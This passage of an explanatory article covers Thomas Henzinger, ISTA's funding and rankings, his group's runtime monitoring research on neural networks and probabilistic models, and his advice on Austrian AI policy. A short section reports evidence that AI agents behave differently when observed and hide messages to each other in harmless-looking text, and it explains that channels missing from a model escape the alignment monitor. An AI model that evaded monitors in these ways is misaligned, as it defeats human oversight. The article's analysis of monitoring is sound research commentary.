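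The provincial auditors concluded in 2021 that Austria had achieved its goal of an excellent institute for basic research. Their audit was of an office building, which cost 9.8 million euros and came in 4.9% under budget. For the science they relied on the evaluations, the ERC success rate (by then almost 48%) and a ranking, so their conclusion carries less weight than it seems to.

ISTA came third in the world in that ranking, the normalized Nature Index for 2019. The index counts papers in selected scientific journals and adjusts for an institution's size. This favours a small institute that hires only researchers in the natural sciences, mathematics and computing and has no undergraduates to teach. The two institutions ahead of it, Weizmann and the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, are also specialised research institutes. In the ordinary index, which favours large institutions,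 ISTA was 500th in 2022. Neither position is a good measure of an individual group's quality, but the third place shows that ISTA could compete with the kind of institute its founders had wanted to copy.

In a debate in the Nationalrat (2024), the lower house of parliament, a speaker ranked the institute with Harvard and MIT and recommended it as a model for new institutions. The evaluation of 2015 does not support that ranking, but the speech shows how much the political tone had changed since 2006.

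### Would the universities have done more with the money?

This objection outlasted the quarrel over the site and became more pressing in 2026, when the government planned to give the public universities 15.5 billion euros for the three years from 2028. The universities' joint conference, uniko, protested that this was 6% less than before. The difference is about a billion euros, or 330 million a year, which is also the most that ISTA can receive.

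Dividing 330 million equally among Austria's 22 public universities would give each 15 million a year. That would help, but would probably not turn any of them into another Weizmann Institute. Universities in the world's top 50 receive on average twice as much funding as those in the top 100, according to the University of Vienna's *#UnisRetten*. If more funding leads to a higher rank (the causation may also run the other way), there is a case for concentrating it. But Austria could have concentrated the money in one or two existing universities, as Germany decided to do.

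A fair test would compare ISTA's professors with university scientists in the same field who were equally accomplished when ISTA hired the professors. It would count what each group cost, excluding undergraduate teaching, and compare their discoveries, grants and doctoral graduates ten years later. Scientists who turned down an offer from ISTA and went to a university would be especially useful for comparison, since ISTA had also judged them good enough to hire. If the ISTA professors did better for the same money, researchers would still need to find out why, because a university could copy long-term funding and early independence without building a new campus.

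It would also help to know how the universities fared as ISTA grew. If they lost as many good scientists as ISTA gained, Austria would have paid mainly to move them around. The recruitment figures from 2015 are evidence against this, because almost all the professors came from abroad. But some of them might have accepted an Austrian university post if offered one on similar terms, and ERC totals don't show whether they would have.

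Martin Hetzer, ISTA's current president, argues in ISTA's *Research organizations welcome commitment to university funding* that Austria needs both independent research institutes and properly funded universities.

### The handover to Hetzer

Finding Henzinger's successor was much easier than finding the first president. According to ISTA, the committee assessed 141 people, and it chose Hetzer almost a year in advance. Hetzer inherited a secure budget and a plan to double the number of groups from 75 to 150 and have more than 2,000 employees by 2036.

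The institute has since grown to more than 90 groups, according to ISTA's *Second Term for President Martin Hetzer* (2026), and so has reached the size projected for 2026 in the 2012 agreement. The board has reappointed Hetzer until the end of 2030. To reach 150 groups on time, ISTA will have to add about six a year, slightly more than the average of five or six under Henzinger, and replace every professor who leaves.

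## AI systems: his group's research and his advice to government

Henzinger's third position is that AI systems need technical checks and a workable legal framework. His research group works on the checks, and he advises the Austrian government on the legal side. AI is only part of the group's work, for which ISTA lists five current projects: autonomous agents and computer-controlled machines, quantitative model checking, the monitoring of software for safety, security and fairness, trustworthy AI, and formal methods for quantum computing. Judging by their titles, four of the five 2026 papers on ISTA's list are about games, strategies or planning, much like his earlier work on what a component can enforce, and the fifth is about monitoring.

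### Why learned systems are hard to verify

Formal verification needs a precise requirement, which many learned systems lack. For example, no engineer can write a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a pedestrian. Programmers train neural networks for such tasks because they cannot write the rule down.

Some learned systems do have a clear requirement, such as a controller that must keep a machine out of danger, but they are hard to verify because they have so many states. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) studied controllers that come with a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the machine. The number must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. While it is positive it may fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall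 at all. If these conditions hold, the machine can never become unsafe. The barrier function serves the same purpose as the statement "at least one light is red" in the proof for the crossing.

The barrier function is often a neural network too, so someone has to check that it meets the conditions. A simple method is to check it at every point of a grid. With ten points per dimension, a machine with two variables requires 100 points and a machine with ten variables requires ten billion. Checking along a single path as long as one side of the grid requires only about ten. The machine will follow only one path, so most of the points checked are states it will never visit. Engineers cannot know the path in advance, but they can often predict the next few seconds.

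Henzinger and his co-authors therefore turned to runtime monitoring, or checking a system's behaviour while it runs. At each observation, their monitor computes a region certain to contain the machine for the next few moments, and a verifier checks the barrier conditions throughout that region. If a vehicle needs 3 seconds to stop and the monitor observes it every 0.1 seconds, the region has to cover the next 3.2 seconds and each check has to finish within 0.1 seconds. The warning then comes early enough for the vehicle to stop before it leaves the region where the barrier function is valid. In a case study of one satellite approaching another, the monitor needed little extra computing time.

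The drawback is that nobody knows before the machine starts whether the controller is safe. The method also needs a safe fallback, such as braking in a vehicle, and an aircraft in flight may not have one.

### Inputs unlike the training data

The group had already used monitors for image classifiers, where the missing requirement is the main problem. A network trained on cats and dogs has to answer "cat" or "dog" even if the picture shows a horse. Some earlier methods checked for low confidence, but networks are not trained to give lower confidence for unfamiliar inputs. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) looked instead at values inside the network, assuming that neurons close to the output take similar values for inputs of the same class and different values for inputs of different classes.

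To build the monitor, they run the training images through the trained network and record the values of the neurons in a late layer for the images that the network classifies correctly. They sort the recordings for each class into groups of similar values and enclose each group in a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each neuron. When the network assigns a new image to a class, the monitor accepts the answer if the neuron values lie in one of the boxes for that class. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

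The paper gives a small example with two neurons and one box per class:

| Class | Recorded values (neuron 1, neuron 2) | Box for neuron 1 | Box for neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48), (0.52, 0.48) | 0.30 to 0.52 | 0.45 to 0.51 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39) | 0 to 0.04 | 0.27 to 0.39 |

If a new input produces the values (0.35, 0.47) and the network classifies it as A, the monitor accepts the result. If the values are (0.20, 0.40), the monitor raises an alarm whichever class the network chooses. It also raises an alarm if the values are (0.02, 0.30) and the network chooses A, because those values are typical of B. The values (0.31, 0.51) lie in a corner of A's box, far from those of any training image, but the monitor would still accept an unknown object that produced them if the network classified it as A. Using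 several smaller boxes leaves fewer empty corners but causes more false alarms.

Boxes are crude but need little memory or computation. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, each box consists of 2,000 numbers, and checking an input against it takes at most 2,000 comparisons. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) describes a later monitor that also uses boxes, chosen over more complicated shapes partly for their efficiency.

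The monitor never raises an alarm for an image used to build its boxes. Henzinger and colleagues also show that every alarm is genuine once no further example of a known class would enlarge the boxes. In practice, that point is hard to identify because the next ordinary picture of a cat may still fall slightly outside. The monitor also misses any unknown object whose values fall inside a box.

### Does the model still fit the machine?

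Henzinger's earlier proofs all depended on models, and an open window was enough to invalidate the thermostat model. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure whether a model still fits the real system. "Alignment" here refers to that fit, rather than to its usual meaning in AI safety, which is whether an AI's goals or behaviour agree with what people want.

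The models are probabilistic. For each state of the system, they give the probability of every possible next state. A model checker can use such a model to calculate, for example, that the system has a 99% probability of avoiding a certain failure. If the real probabilities differ from those in the model, the 99% may be wrong.

At every step, the monitor takes the model's prediction for the next state, waits until the system has moved, and scores the prediction against what happened. One of the two scoring rules in the paper is the Brier score, which adds up, over all possible outcomes, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not). Scores range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

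Suppose the system is a coin and the model gives heads a probability of 70%. The model then scores (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3² = 0.18 if the coin lands heads and 0.7² + (0.3 − 1)² = 0.98 if it lands tails. If the coin is fair, the model's expected score is 0.58, compared with 0.5 for a model with the right probabilities. The true probabilities always give the best (lowest) expected score.

The alignment score is the average of these expected scores over all steps so far. The monitor cannot calculate it exactly, because that would require the true probabilities. It averages the scores it has observed and reports an interval that extends by *ε* on either side of this average:

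*ε = (√(2.13·N·g + 1.76·σ²·g²) + 1.33·σ·g) / t*

*g = 2 ln(π ln N / √6) + ln(2/δ)*

*t* is the number of steps, *σ* is the width of the scoring range (2 for the Brier score), and *δ* is the error probability that the user accepts. *N*, which measures how much the scores vary, is the sum of the squared differences between each score and the average of the scores before it, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. For the fair coin and an error probability of 5%, *ε* is about 0.07 after 1,000 tosses and 0.02 after 10,000.

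The interval has at least a 95% probability of containing the true alignment score at every step of the run, however long it lasts, so an operator can check the monitor at any time and as often as necessary. An ordinary 95% confidence interval guarantees this only for a single check fixed in advance. The guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities change over time, but the monitor must be able to observe every state in full. The monitor stores only three numbers, and each step takes about a quarter of a millisecond even when the model has a million possible outcomes.

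A single score is hard to interpret, because some systems are less predictable than others. The correct model of a fair coin scores 0.5, while a wrong model that gives heads an 80% chance when the true chance is 90% scores only 0.2. The differential version of the monitor therefore runs a second model as well and averages the difference between the two models' scores. Once the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the monitor can determine which model has predicted better.

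Henzinger and colleagues tested this on eight systems from a standard collection for the probabilistic model checker PRISM. They corrupted the correct model of each system either by adding random noise to the probabilities or by inverting them, so that unlikely steps became likely. They then compared each corrupted model with four references: the correct model, a guess that all states are equally likely, a guess that all possible next states are equally likely, and an "expert" halfway between this last guess and the correct model. They ran each comparison five times for 1,000 steps.

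The inverted models lost every comparison, after 29 to 78 steps on average. They did worse even than the guess that all states are equally likely. The noise was harder to detect. On five systems the monitor found the noisy model worse than the correct one after an average of 71 to 105 steps, but on the other three it reached no verdict in 1,000 steps. In those three cases the noisy model also beat the expert, so the noise had probably done little damage. These are good results, but they do not show how the monitor would perform on a real car or factory, because the systems were small mathematical models and the researchers had introduced the errors themselves.

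Because not every error in a model matters for the requirement, the weighted version lets the user give more weight to certain states and steps. In one example, a model of a bank correctly predicts that 70% of applicants from one group and 40% from another receive a loan, but is wrong about how many applicants belong to each group. The gap between the two rates, a common measure of fairness, does not depend on the sizes of the groups. The ordinary monitor reports a mismatch, while the weighted one, which counts only the predictions about loan decisions, correctly does not. In another example, safety depends on the system never leaving a certain set of states. The weighted monitor puts most weight on steps out of the set and detects the mismatch sooner than the ordinary one. Users have to choose the weights themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no systematic method for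 deriving them from a requirement.

### Can a monitor detect harm?

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that monitoring cannot reliably detect harm. He cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently powerful systems, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an action will cause harm. He also cites practical evidence that monitoring works less well when AI agents know someone is observing them, and that agents can hide messages to each other in harmless-looking text.

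The proof does not apply to Henzinger's alignment monitor, which averages scores it has already observed rather than predicting harm. A computer can always calculate such an average. Großmann himself accepts that AI systems can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

His argument does apply to anyone who concludes from a good alignment score that a system is safe. The score is an average over past behavior, so it is slow to show a change. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time for 10,000 tosses, as the model predicts, and then switches to 30%. After another 100 tosses, the average score has risen by only about 0.003, while the interval extends about 0.018 on either side. A monitor that counted only recent tosses would react sooner, but its intervals would be wider. A rare disaster would also barely move the average. And the monitor uses only what its states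 record, so messages an agent sent through a channel missing from the model would not affect the score.

So the monitor is useful for a system that engineers have already modelled and verified, because it can warn them that the proof may no longer apply. It offers much less protection against an AI agent acting freely on the internet, because nobody has a complete model of such an agent.

Other researchers are extending formal monitoring to language models. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, check rules such as "do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization". A language model labels the relevant events in the monitored system's inputs and outputs, and a program uses temporal logic to check whether their order breaks the rule. Small models used this way detected violations at least as well as leading models that judged the whole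 record alone. The method fails if the labels are wrong and can only enforce rules that someone has written down, but it supports Henzinger's view that technical checks on AI are feasible.

### What he has advised the government

Henzinger had wanted to return to full-time science, but less than a year after leaving the presidency he was again leading a new institution, as chairman of FORWIT. The council replaced two older advisory councils and has twelve members, including scientists and company executives. When ISTA (2023) congratulated him on becoming chairman, it also described him as a member of the ERC's Scientific Council, which sets the ERC's strategy for funding research.

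FORWIT's advice on AI began with the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 but leaves much of its implementation to the member states. That October, FORWIT and the government's AI advisory board published a joint recommendation, *Empfehlung für die Schaffung von Rahmenbedingungen zur optimalen Entwicklung und Nutzung* (2024), which Henzinger signed with the board's chairman, Horst Bischof. It calls for implementation that is uniform across Europe and serves its purpose, and for putting opportunities first while giving risks appropriate attention.

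In a statement in FORWIT's *AI: What the next Government must do*, Henzinger asked for an implementation "without excessive restrictions". This phrase, the best known from that month, does not appear in the joint text. He did not say which restrictions he would consider excessive. In the same statement he called it an alarm signal that none of the leading AI companies comes from Europe.

On 9 October 2026, FORWIT's working group on AI published a policy brief by Henzinger, Bischof and four others. The group's joint position, according to FORWIT's *AI Agenda Austria* (2026), which announced the brief, is that Austria should become known as a "Trusted AI Jurisdiction", a country with mature, binding rules and a certification system that together ensure AI is lawful, ethical and technically robust. In his own remarks, Henzinger spoke mainly about speed, saying that the quality of the strategy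 alone would not be decisive and that Austria had to turn it quickly into research, innovation, economic value and benefits for society.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Rules can be binding without being excessive, and a company that sells AI products across Europe benefits if every country applies the same ones. But if the rules are uniform, Austria can stand out only by applying them better than its neighbours, for example with faster decisions or more expert examiners. A stricter Austrian certificate would conflict with the uniform rules Henzinger called for in 2024. FORWIT did not say in its announcement whether it meant better application or a stricter certificate. Henzinger's emphasis has still changed, from warning against too much regulation in 2024 to presenting good regulation as an advantage for Austria in a paper he co-wrote two years later.

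Certification also requires something measurable. Monitors like those of Henzinger's group could provide evidence of technical robustness, and the group has developed some for fairness. But "ethical" would have to be defined as a precise requirement before any monitor could check it.

### The missing authority

Critics of the government's AI policy want a supervisory authority before a new strategy. The AI Act requires each country to name a market surveillance authority, and the Austrian Greens complained in September that the government had missed the August 2025 deadline by more than a year. Transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes have applied since 2 August 2026, but people in Austria have nowhere to report violations (Grüne, 2026). In *Österreichs KI-Strategie* (2026), the digital rights group epicenter.works demands independent supervision of AI and a right to have a human make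 the final decision.

The critics have a strong case that an authority to enforce the rules should come first, because without one a "Trusted AI Jurisdiction" would have little to base its reputation on. The 2024 recommendation did call for an independent national centre for AI, but the centre was meant to provide training and computing power rather than supervision.

The government presented its own draft on 19 November 2026. The Bundeskanzleramt's *KI-Agenda* (2026) has fifteen fields of action and aims to keep Austria capable of acting, prosperous and humane. It is open for public consultation, and the final strategy is due in the first half of 2027. Januschewsky (2026), a consultant who advises businesses on the AI Act, writes in *KI-Strategie Österreich* that the agenda leaves out the missing authority. The draft also includes a plan for a United Nations centre for AI in Vienna to study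 the abilities and risks of powerful systems. State secretary Alexander Pröll, who is in charge of the strategy, said in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) that the centre was expressly not about new bans or additional regulation.

Henzinger's view of severe risks from AI, such as people losing control of advanced systems, is unknown. A brief search of the German-language press found no interview in which he discusses them. The 2024 joint recommendation mentions the misuse of AI, but in connection with public trust, the media and threats to democracy.
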